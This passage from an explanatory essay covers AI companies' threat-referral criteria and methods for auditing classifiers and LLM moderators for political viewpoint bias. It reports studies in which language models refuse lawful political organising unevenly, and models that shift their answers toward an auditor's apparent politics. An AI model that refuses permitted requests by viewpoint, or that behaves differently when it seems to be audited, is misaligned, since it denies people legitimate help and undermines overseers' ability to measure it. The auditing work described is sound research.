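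The attacker had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and an automated system had passed the posts to staff. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account.

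O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer the case, and under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June. It isn't clear whether OpenAI made this change before or after the shooting. The letter says only that work on the criteria began several months earlier, and OpenAI had not answered Global News's question about the timing.

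Pressure on OpenAI continued after the letter. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, wanted the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). When BetaKit asked, OpenAI did not specifically confirm that it would apply the new criteria retroactively (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). In April, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of the company after reading a different gunman's conversations with ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

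Calling the police may well have been the right decision even in June, before the shooting, since a dozen OpenAI employees took the possibility seriously. But judging the old criteria also requires knowing how many other users described similar scenarios that month and never hurt anyone, which OpenAI is in the best position to count. It is also unknown whether a police visit in June would have prevented an attack eight months later.

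### Why one missed case lowers the threshold

When an AI company misses an attacker, the public hears about it and the company may be sued, but the public seldom hears about it when a company reports a harmless user. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, says that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people, even when they know some of those people shouldn't be targeted.

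Let $p$ be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, $C$ the cost of reporting a harmless user, and $L$ the cost of failing to report an attacker. A company that wants to minimize its expected costs should report the user when

$pL > (1-p)C$, or equivalently $p > \frac{C}{C+L}$

If the company considers a missed attack 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it should report anyone whose risk is above 5%. If a massacre and a criminal investigation lead it to consider a missed attack 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, even though its users are no more dangerous than before.

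The figures below are invented.

| What the user wrote | Users | Future attackers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a weapon and a time | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| A threat with some of these details | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Violent scenarios without a plan | 20,000 | 4 | 0.02% |

At the 5% threshold, the company reports 50 people, of whom 45 are harmless. At 0.1%, it reports 1,050, of whom 1,041 are harmless. With the lower threshold, it catches nine attackers instead of five but produces 23 times as many false alarms. To catch the last four, it would have to report another 20,000 people.

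Many people would accept a thousand brief police visits to stop four attacks, but the choice is harder if the police also detain people. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI for allegedly discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI provided his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an investigator may have trouble telling a plan from a role-play.

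Another referral produced much stronger evidence because the police could check what a man had told ChatGPT against what he had done. OpenAI reported the Florida man, who had described plans to rape and kill a former girlfriend. When the police contacted her, she had screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today.

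OpenAI's more flexible criteria may also give users' opinions more weight. A target, a weapon and a date are evidence of a plan. When they are missing, a reviewer has to rely more on tone, fixation and hostility, which a peaceful critic of the police may also show. OpenAI has milder options for such cases. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. In the formula, $C$ is much smaller for a closed chat than for a police visit, so a lower threshold is easier to justify.

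### Anthropic and anti-AI activists

AI companies have good reason to worry about their staff's safety. In August 2026 a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him and notified the San Francisco police. He said he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had neither arrested nor charged him. Days after those messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed, according to press reports that Brinsa cites. Earlier, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a man whom the protest group Stop AI had once described as an organizer.

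*Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) argues that Anthropic's response goes well beyond threats. The article appeared in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, on September 9 and draws on job postings, a 2025 podcast interview with Anthropic security managers, and the company's statements to the Wall Street Journal.

The most relevant job posting is for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", with terrorism, crime and activism among the examples. In the podcast, one manager said that a monitoring company called Samdesk had warned Anthropic that a protest would start earlier than planned, which gave an executive time to take another route and use a hotel's service entrance. Another manager wanted security work to become more "predictive and preventative". Anthropic told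 the Journal that it tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process".

These sources show that Anthropic monitors some protests, tracks some individuals, and lists activism as a threat in at least one job posting. Boguslaw interprets this as a "pre-crime" system for monitoring people who oppose rapid AI development. That may be right, but the quoted material doesn't show that Anthropic gives activists risk scores or tracks individual critics who have made no threats. Someone who knows where a crowd is outside a hotel can avoid it without identifying the people in it. Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment.

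The posting's wording is still a problem because an analyst who follows it literally could open a file on someone for organizing lawful protests. If the posting had listed threats, trespassing and attempts to block exits, it would have covered the same security risks without including everyone who campaigns against the company.

Strong language about AI is also a poor sign that someone is dangerous. As Platformer points out in *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A classifier that treated such fears as a warning sign could flag Altman as well as the protesters outside OpenAI.

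The best evidence for Anthropic's approach is that its security team was already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents it reported to the police, according to the Journal article that Boguslaw quotes. But this evidence doesn't include how many people the team was tracking in total. Five out of 20 would suggest that the team chooses well, while five out of 5,000 would not.

### Referrals without known outcomes

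OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries were involved, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does give exact counts of some other reports, including 126,597 about child safety in the first half of 2026.

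A false positive rate for all users would reveal very little, because it would be tiny even if every referral were a mistake. Outsiders need to know what share of the referrals were correct. They can't work this out from an arrest count alone, because the police may arrest a harmless person or prevent an attack without arresting anyone. They would also need the results separated by viewpoint to find out whether critics of the police or of AI companies are reported on weaker evidence.

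OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", but hasn't specified which measures it will include.

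## How can an auditor test whether a classifier penalizes a viewpoint?

An auditor who can send inputs to a classifier can test whether a viewpoint changes the score by writing a matched pair, two harmless texts that differ only in viewpoint, and comparing their scores. Because both texts are harmless by design, the auditor doesn't need to know how many people with that viewpoint go on to do harm. The auditor also doesn't need to know how the AI company's police referrals turned out, which outsiders usually can't find out.

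Real posts are much harder to interpret than matched pairs, which hold rudeness constant. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that pro-Palestinian comments on Reddit had higher average toxicity scores than pro-Israel ones, and the gap varied by topic. The classifier may have penalized the pro-Palestinian view, or those comments may have been ruder.

### Building the pairs

The auditor first defines harm without mentioning any opinion. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, does this well by recording a comment's stance and toxicity separately. A comment is toxic if its writer uses an insult, a threat, a slur or something similar, and civil disagreement never counts. A scheme for German posts in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) also separates criticism of the government from the wish to overthrow it violently.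 But it defines criticism as "legitimate, legal, factual", so a rater could decide that a peaceful complaint with factual errors doesn't count as criticism.

Next, the auditor chooses opposed viewpoints. Comparing left-wing and right-wing views isn't enough, since a classifier could treat both parties equally and still penalize people who distrust both. By adding a neutral third version of the text, the auditor can also tell whether the classifier penalizes one side or favors the other.

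Writing the pairs is the hardest part. Suppose an auditor pairs "The police lied about what happened at the demonstration" with "The police told the truth about what happened at the demonstration". Only the first is an accusation, so a gap in their scores might just reflect hostility. "The protesters lied about what happened at the demonstration" is a better second sentence because it makes the same accusation against the opposite side.

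In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. The versions were unusually similar, differing only in the city names and the word for the government.

People with different political views then read the halves separately and rate how harmful and how hostile each one is. The auditor keeps a pair only if most raters on each side consider both halves harmless. Raters from one side wouldn't be enough, because party loyalty can affect how people judge a statement. In an experiment by Hanel and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Democrats and Republicans agreed more with the same saying when it seemed to come from their own party. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026),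 Stray applied a similar rule to AI answers on controversial questions, with 7,434 participants. Stray counts an answer as neutral if people with opposing views approve of it strongly and about equally.

Language models are a poor substitute for human raters. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), AI judges detect political framing two to three times as often as people do.

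The auditor also needs harmful pairs, such as the same threat made by a critic and by a supporter of the police, because a classifier that flags nothing would pass a test made only of harmless texts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Harmful pairs also show whether a classifier misses threats from one side more often.

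### Measuring the difference

Finally, the auditor submits all the texts in random order, with the same settings, over a short period. The invented results below are for a classifier that scored 400 harmless pairs.

| | Other version flagged | Other version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting version flagged | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Dissenting version not flagged | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 30 | 370 | 400 |

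The false positive rate is 12.5% (50 of 400) for the dissenting versions and 7.5% (30 of 400) for the others, a gap of 5 percentage points. The classifier's decision differs between the two versions in 40 pairs (10%).

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 360 pairs in which both halves got the same decision, since they favor neither viewpoint. If the viewpoint made no difference, each of the other 40 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number of pairs flagged only in the dissenting version and $c$ the number flagged only in the other:

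$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 audits (p about 0.002). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.9 to 8.1 points. Treating the texts as 800 unrelated items would have given a p-value of about 0.018, so pairing makes the same data considerably more informative.

The mean score gap is the average, across all pairs, of the dissenting version's score minus the other version's. It can reveal a penalty that doesn't yet change any decisions but could if the operator lowers the threshold. It can also hide penalties, since the average is zero if dissent raises the score by 10 points in half of the pairs and lowers it by 10 in the rest.

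Some classifiers give different answers to the same text on different runs, so the share of flips needs a baseline. The auditor can get one by submitting every text twice. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they can inflate the 10% share but are unlikely to produce a split of 30 to 10.

An auditor needs many pairs to detect a small penalty. With the same share of flips, a gap of 1 point would take about 3,800 pairs to reach the usual 5% significance level. The pairs must also be reasonably independent. If an auditor makes 400 pairs by filling in 20 sentence templates, one odd template can affect 20 results. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by grouping their results by topic when they calculated the uncertainty.

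Finding no statistically significant gap doesn't prove equal treatment, because the audit may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test instead assumes that there is a gap large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The auditor decides before the test how large that gap would have to be.

### Results for political viewpoints

Few researchers have run this kind of test on political opinions, and their results are mixed. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to rate the toxicity of 5,000 harmless news comments. Before each comment, they put a short introduction that presented it as part of a discussion about some topic. The table gives the change in the false positive rate, in percentage points, compared with a neutral introduction.

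| Topic in the introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | +0.26 | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Workplace | +0.14 | +0.36 | −0.54 |
| Democrats | 0.00 | +0.38 | +0.18 |
| Republicans | +0.16 | +1.16 | +1.06 |

All three models raised more false alarms after a mention of Republicans than after a mention of Democrats. The difference was small, about 39 comments in 5,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8 for GPT-4 Turbo. It also isn't clear whose viewpoint the models penalized. In a discussion about Republicans, "they never learn" could be a Republican's remark about someone else or an attack on Republicans. To find out, an auditor would have to state the opinion in the comment itself.

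Stray found that by default, answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. An auditor can't tell from a model's answers to political questions which harmless posts it would flag, so this finding doesn't show that the first four are harsher on conservatives when moderating posts.

Liu and colleagues found much larger effects. They measured refusals rather than risk scores, but refusals also depend on what a model treats as too dangerous or sensitive. The four models developed in China refused 86.1% of requests set in China, but only 24.0% of the same requests when set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when set in an invented place. They refused requests that opposed the government 15 percentage points more often than requests that supported it. Requests for help organizing other people were refused 27 points more often than requests for help expressing an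 opinion. The models refused even requests for help with peaceful mobilization in favor of the government 53.7% of the time.

The four models developed in the United States refused far less often, but opposing the government still raised their refusal rate by about 14 percentage points when the user wanted to organize others. It made no difference when the user only wanted to express an opinion. These models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the rest, so nearly all of the increase came from requests to organize against the Chinese government.

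The same study shows why an auditor should vary the viewpoint within each model instead of comparing groups of models. Liu and colleagues also matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 equally severe non-political ones. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when they reshuffled the country labels among the eight models in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. Dropping two of the American models changed the difference to −0.9 points.

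### Other tests and what they miss

A functional test suite is a collection of short cases sorted by the skill each one tests. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a hate speech classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". The best-known suite is *HateCheck* (2020), for which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues chose 29 functions based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Its successor, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), covers ten languages and includes harmless sentences that quote hate speech to oppose it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines whether language models follow their own written policies when people reclaim slurs used against them.

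A test suite for political dissent could include sentences that call a minister a liar, quote an extremist slogan to condemn it, or urge people to attend a lawful protest. The results would show which of these kinds of harmless speech a classifier gets wrong. However, the suite can reveal a viewpoint penalty only if it also includes the opposing view. Short sentences written for a test may also not resemble what people post.

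Word-substitution tests take less work. The auditor swaps a word such as "police" for "bus company" in thousands of sentences and checks whether the scores change. This quickly identifies a classifier that reacts to particular words, but some swaps produce nonsense, and the test misses opinions expressed without any of the chosen words. Wang and colleagues found that roughly half of GPT-4o's false alarms on harmless comments involved no offensive terms, so a list of suspicious words would not explain many of the errors.

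Subgroup AUC uses real texts that people have already labeled. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The auditor calculates it separately for each viewpoint and compares the two. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, which is convenient when nobody outside the company knows the threshold. But it can miss the very penalty that the auditor is looking for, as in these invented scores:

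| | Harmless texts | Harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting | 30, 40, 50 | 60, 70, 80 |
| Other | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 60 |

Every dissenting text scores 20 points more than its counterpart. Yet the AUC is 1 in both rows, because each harmful text scores higher than every harmless text in its own row. At a threshold of 35, the classifier would flag two of the three harmless dissenting texts and none of the other harmless ones. The auditor can detect the penalty by comparing scores across the rows, where a harmful text from the second row scores higher than a harmless dissenting one only 78% of the time, counting ties as half.

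While a language model processes a text, it computes thousands of internal numbers. A concept probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains to predict from those numbers whether the text expresses dissent. Accurate predictions aren't evidence that the model penalizes dissent, since any model that understands the text should contain this information. In a test by Liu and colleagues, three of the Chinese models correctly recognized 95.2% of critical requests as not involving any organizing. The Chinese models still refused 42% of such requests.

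The auditor therefore also has to change the classifier's internal numbers and see whether the decision changes. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name. When the researchers strengthened the internal features linked to refusal, the model refused steadily more of the harmful prompts but still refused none of the harmless ones. The researchers leave a controlled test of political framing to future work. This method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company selling a risk classifier is unlikely to give an auditor.

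### Testing distrust, nonconformity and unusual reading

Distrust of authority is the easiest of the three traits to test because people express it in words. The auditor can change the target of the distrust (the police, a health agency, the employer) and keep the tone the same. An audit of an insider-threat tool needs at least one pair about the employer, since the tool may penalize complaints about management but not about the government.

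To test whether a classifier penalizes the politics of a reading list or only its rarity, an auditor can give the same fictional person three lists of equal length, one of bestsellers, one of obscure books on beekeeping, and one of equally obscure books on anarchism. The books on all three lists should be bought from the same shops on the same dates. If both obscure lists raise the score, the classifier penalizes rarity, but if only the anarchist list does, it penalizes the subject. The auditor should repeat the test with different titles, because a single notorious book could otherwise account for the result.

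Nonconformity appears mostly in habits, so testing whether a classifier penalizes it requires profiles of whole people. Two fictional employees might have identical access rights, file transfers and working hours, while one eats alone and skips the company party. To test an anomaly detector, the auditor has to add the profiles to data on a realistic workforce. Adding them one at a time is better, because 50 identical profiles of people who eat alone would make that habit look normal.

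Profiles also let the auditor test combinations of traits, since one trait may affect the classifier's result only when another is present. The American models, for example, penalized opposition only when the user wanted to organize people. Three traits that are each either present or absent give eight versions of each person, so 50 basic profiles produce 400. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses whole profiles to study recommendations on social media. It first estimates a trait's average effect, then its effect for each persona. The second estimate would reveal a penalty that applies only to some kinds of people.

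The position of a trait in a long profile can also affect the result. Hartmann and colleagues report in their review of Perspective API that the toxicity classifier scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An auditor who put the dissenting opinion at the end of a page would have found no penalty, even if the classifier penalized the same opinion in shorter texts.

### Auditing language models that act as moderators

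When the classifier is a language model with a written policy, the auditor tests the model and the policy together. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes this kind of classifier as too unstable to rely on without further checks.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Adding detail to the policy left 95% of Gemma 4's decisions and 96% of Qwen3.5's unchanged on random posts. But the 4% or 5% that changed is about as large as the gap in the worked example, and decisions on borderline dissent may be less stable than those on random posts. The auditor should therefore use the operator's exact policy for both halves of every pair, then repeat the audit with a few rewordings of that policy.

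Roles and cues in the prompt can also change how a model classifies content. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models adopt politically extreme personas and classify harmful content. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but how readily the models labeled content harmful varied with the persona's ideology, and their judgments tended to favor the persona's side. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that political personas influenced models with little safety training more than models with extensive safety training. The models with extensive safety training were also more accurate at detecting hate speech (69.0% against 64.1%).

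An auditor's apparent politics can change the result. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models that answered more like Democrats than Republicans by default. When the prompt presented the user as conservative, this lean collapsed and in several cases reversed. An audit of a moderator should therefore look like ordinary traffic, with no sign that someone is studying political bias.

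Results for one moderation system don't necessarily apply to another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on the same content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they classified as harmful. For example, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while some other systems based their classification on the sentence's overall sentiment.

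The same system can also change without notice. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Average refusal rates across the systems they monitored were between 1.2% and 3.9%. But between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, though OpenAI hadn't announced any change. GPT-5's did not rise. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the increase was roughly four more refused pages.

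Repeated runs help separate such a change from noise. After GPT-4.1 began refusing some pages about abortion, Dai and colleagues submitted several pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page during the regular monitoring. A single run would have missed the refusals of that page a quarter of the time.

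An auditor should record evasive answers and reduced visibility as well as refusals and removals. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Similarly, a moderation system might leave a critic's post up but show it to fewer people.

Testing 400 pairs of texts with three wordings of the policy and five runs each takes 12,000 queries, and companies often limit or charge for access. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose the most informative texts. A program builds two imitations of the classifier that both roughly fit the scores collected so far, one with the largest possible AUC gap between two groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the classifier on the texts that the two imitations score most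 differently.

On news comments, the program estimated the AUC gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while ordinary stratified sampling needed 5,956. The researchers had built a large bias into the classifier for that test, with a gap of about 0.14. When they audited GPT-4.1-mini on biographies, the real gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself. The method saves the most queries when the bias is severe. Because it estimates an AUC gap, it can miss a penalty that raises all of a group's scores equally.

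### Does changing the viewpoint also change the meaning or the risk?

An operator whose classifier fails an audit may object that the paired sentences weren't equivalent. "The police lied" accuses public officials of abusing their power, while "the protesters lied" does not, so the different scores might reflect different meanings.

Language models do react to a change in a statement's named source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* describes a statement supporting Taiwan's independence that received 85% agreement with no named source and 0% when researchers attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. The label therefore changed both who the speaker was and how well the opinion fitted the speaker. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the same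 label lowered agreement with political statements by about 24% for DeepSeek Reasoner but only 2.6% for o3-mini. These figures measure agreement, not judgments of harm.

In a test of a content moderator, the halves of a harmless pair don't have to mean the same thing. If raters on each side agree that neither half is harmful, the correct decision is the same for both, so a difference in false positive rates is a difference in errors. This argument is weaker for the mean score gap, since a slight difference in tone could reasonably move a score without causing a wrong decision.

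Requiring agreement from both sides, though, removes the most contested opinions from the audit, and those may be the ones a classifier penalizes most. The auditor can report results for the discarded pairs separately, without calling every flag among them a mistake.

Control versions can rule out some other explanations. Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test with a 10-point margin and found similar refusal rates for foreign and invented places, so the jump for China wasn't a reaction to place names in general. When the activity was apolitical, a request to organize it raised the Chinese models' refusals by only 8 points instead of 27. But moving a protest to China changes the real danger to its organizer, and rewording the request can't remove that difference.

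The objection is much stronger against audits of tools that predict what a person will do. A harmless comment may still carry some information about its writer. In the electricity company example, a matched pair would reveal the whole 43-point gap between the critic of the police and the football fan. But the auditor would need evidence about how critics and other employees behave to know that a weak link between criticism and sabotage justified about 9 of those points.

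## How can bias be told from a real difference in conduct?

Matched pairs hold conduct equal by design, but the people a live system flags may differ in conduct as well as opinion. If a platform flags critics of the government three times as often as supporters, it may be judging critics by a stricter standard, or critics may be breaking the rules more often.

A flag rate combines both explanations. Let $b$ be the share of a group's posts that break the rules, $s$ the classifier's sensitivity, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of the group's posts that it flags is

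$F = bs + (1-b)f$

The figures below are invented.

| | Posts that break the rules | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A, critics | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% |
| Platform A, supporters | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Platform B, critics | 2% | 80% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Platform B, supporters | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% |

Platform A flags critics more than three times as often as supporters, but its error rates are the same for both groups. Platform B flags both groups equally often, but it is more than seven times as likely to flag a harmless post by a critic as a harmless post by a supporter. Someone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that Platform A is the biased one.

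### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

American conservatives have long complained that social media companies punish them for their politics. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a *Nature* study of this complaint. Mosleh and four colleagues identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly chose 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

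The researchers then examined which news sites these people had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. Since fact-checkers might lean left, a politically balanced group of 970 ordinary Americans rated the sites too. By the balanced group's ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters also shared more of them when only the Republican raters counted, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*

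The researchers simulated a neutral rule in which every low-quality link carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever shares it. Someone who shares 10 such links has a 9.6% chance of suspension, and someone who shares 40 has a 33% chance. The rule would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters, according to the result quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*.

The simulation shows that a neutral rule could have produced a large gap, but not that Twitter applied a neutral rule. Mosleh and colleagues don't rule out some bias, and Reason notes that we still don't know exactly why Twitter suspended these users. The Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots, which is a separate reason for suspension. The difference between the simulated ratio of 2.41 and the real one of 4.4 doesn't measure bias, because the researchers chose the 1% as an example and Twitter enforced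 many other rules.

Balancing the raters by party offsets party loyalty, but Democrats and Republicans may both distrust sites they have never heard of. A rule based on their ratings could therefore penalize people who read obscure sources, whatever their party.

A website's reputation is also a crude proxy for whether a particular post is true. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) instead examined individual posts, using 218,382 notes that members of X's Community Notes program proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that raters with differing outlooks agreed were helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a separate random sample, so the gap isn't explained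 by Republicans posting more.

This makes it hard to blame the whole gap on left-leaning fact-checkers. But the raters' agreement still rests on human judgment, and Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs that raters in this program had begun to guess what the consensus would be.

A neutral rule can also hurt a minority. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a platform removes only toxic content, but the removals change what people read and write in ways that can disadvantage ideological minorities. That may be a reason to change the rule, but it is different from the platform misjudging the minority's posts.

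### Auditing live decisions

To tell bias from a real difference in conduct, an auditor needs people to judge the posts again. With access to the platform's records, the auditor divides each group's posts into flagged and unflagged and draws a random sample from each set. Raters then label the posts without seeing the score, the platform's decision or the author's name, because someone who knows a post was flagged may look harder for a fault. As with matched pairs, the raters should include people from both sides.

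Flagged posts are rare, so the auditor samples a much larger fraction of them and corrects for this afterward. Each sampled post gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. In this invented example, each group wrote a million posts:

| | Critics | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless in the flagged sample | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 5 |
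| Unflagged posts | 996,000 | 998,000 |
| Harmless in the unflagged sample | 1,990 of 2,000 | 1,990 of 2,000 |
| Weight of each | 498 | 499 |
| Estimated false positive rate | 0.20% | 0.10% |

For critics, the 200 harmless flagged posts represent 2,000 posts, and the 1,990 harmless unflagged posts represent about 991,000, so the false positive rate is 0.20%. Without the weights, both groups would have a rate of 9.1% (200 of 2,190), which would hide the difference between them.

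This audit needs only 4,800 labels. An auditor who can't pick out the flagged posts in advance has to take a plain random sample, which costs far more. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two false positive rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many harmless posts from each group:

$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$

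For false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, $n$ is about 23,500 per group, which would yield only about 24 false positives in one group and 47 in the other. An employer with 4,000 staff would have to pool its data with other employers to run this test.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) audited a random sample of tweets for hate speech. The sample came from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Each was captured ten minutes after posting, so the data included tweets that later disappeared. Three trained native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets, and the researchers checked five months later which were still online. Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so even this sample could detect only large differences in how Twitter treated milder and more violent hate.

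A classifier may wrongly flag critics more often than supporters without penalizing their views, because some harmless posts come closer to breaking the rules than others. When Tonneau and colleagues ran hate speech classifiers on a set of tweets, an average of 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores were offensive but not hateful. If critics swear more than supporters, that alone could produce the gap, so the auditor should compare posts that raters found equally rude or test matched pairs.

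### Why the outcome test can mislead

The outcome test takes less work because it looks only at flagged cases. It compares precision, the share of flags that prove correct, across groups. If an operator flags critics on weaker evidence, the flags on critics should be wrong more often. Researchers have looked for racial bias in police searches the same way, by comparing how often officers find something illegal when they search people of different races.

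In the example above, half the flags in each group were correct, so the outcome test would find no difference, even though the false positive rate was twice as high for critics. Bias affects the cases close to the threshold, while precision is averaged over every flagged case, including the obvious ones. If one group has more obvious cases, its precision will be higher even if both groups are held to the same standard.

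Suppose that we know the true probability that each post breaks the rules, and that two platforms have these posts above 30%:

| | Posts at 40% risk | Posts at 60% risk | Posts at 90% risk | Threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform C, critics | 0 | 200 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| Platform C, supporters | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 75% |
| Platform D, critics | 100 | 0 | 100 | 30% | 65% |
| Platform D, supporters | 100 | 200 | 0 | 50% | 60% |

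Platform C uses one threshold for everyone, but its lower precision for critics makes it look biased against them. Platform D does treat critics more harshly, flagging their posts at 40% risk while ignoring supporters' posts with the same risk. Yet its flags on critics are correct more often, because half of them are for blatant violations.

The Community Notes data allow a rough outcome test, although Renault and colleagues don't call it one. Raters upheld 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If the test were reliable, this gap would suggest that note writers flagged Democrats on weaker grounds. But Republicans may have written more plainly false posts, and some Democrats attract many notes with little chance of being upheld. Raters upheld 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts, for example. The comparison of right-wing and Islamist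 referrals to Prevent has the same weakness, since one group may contain more obvious cases.

### Arrests and removals as labels

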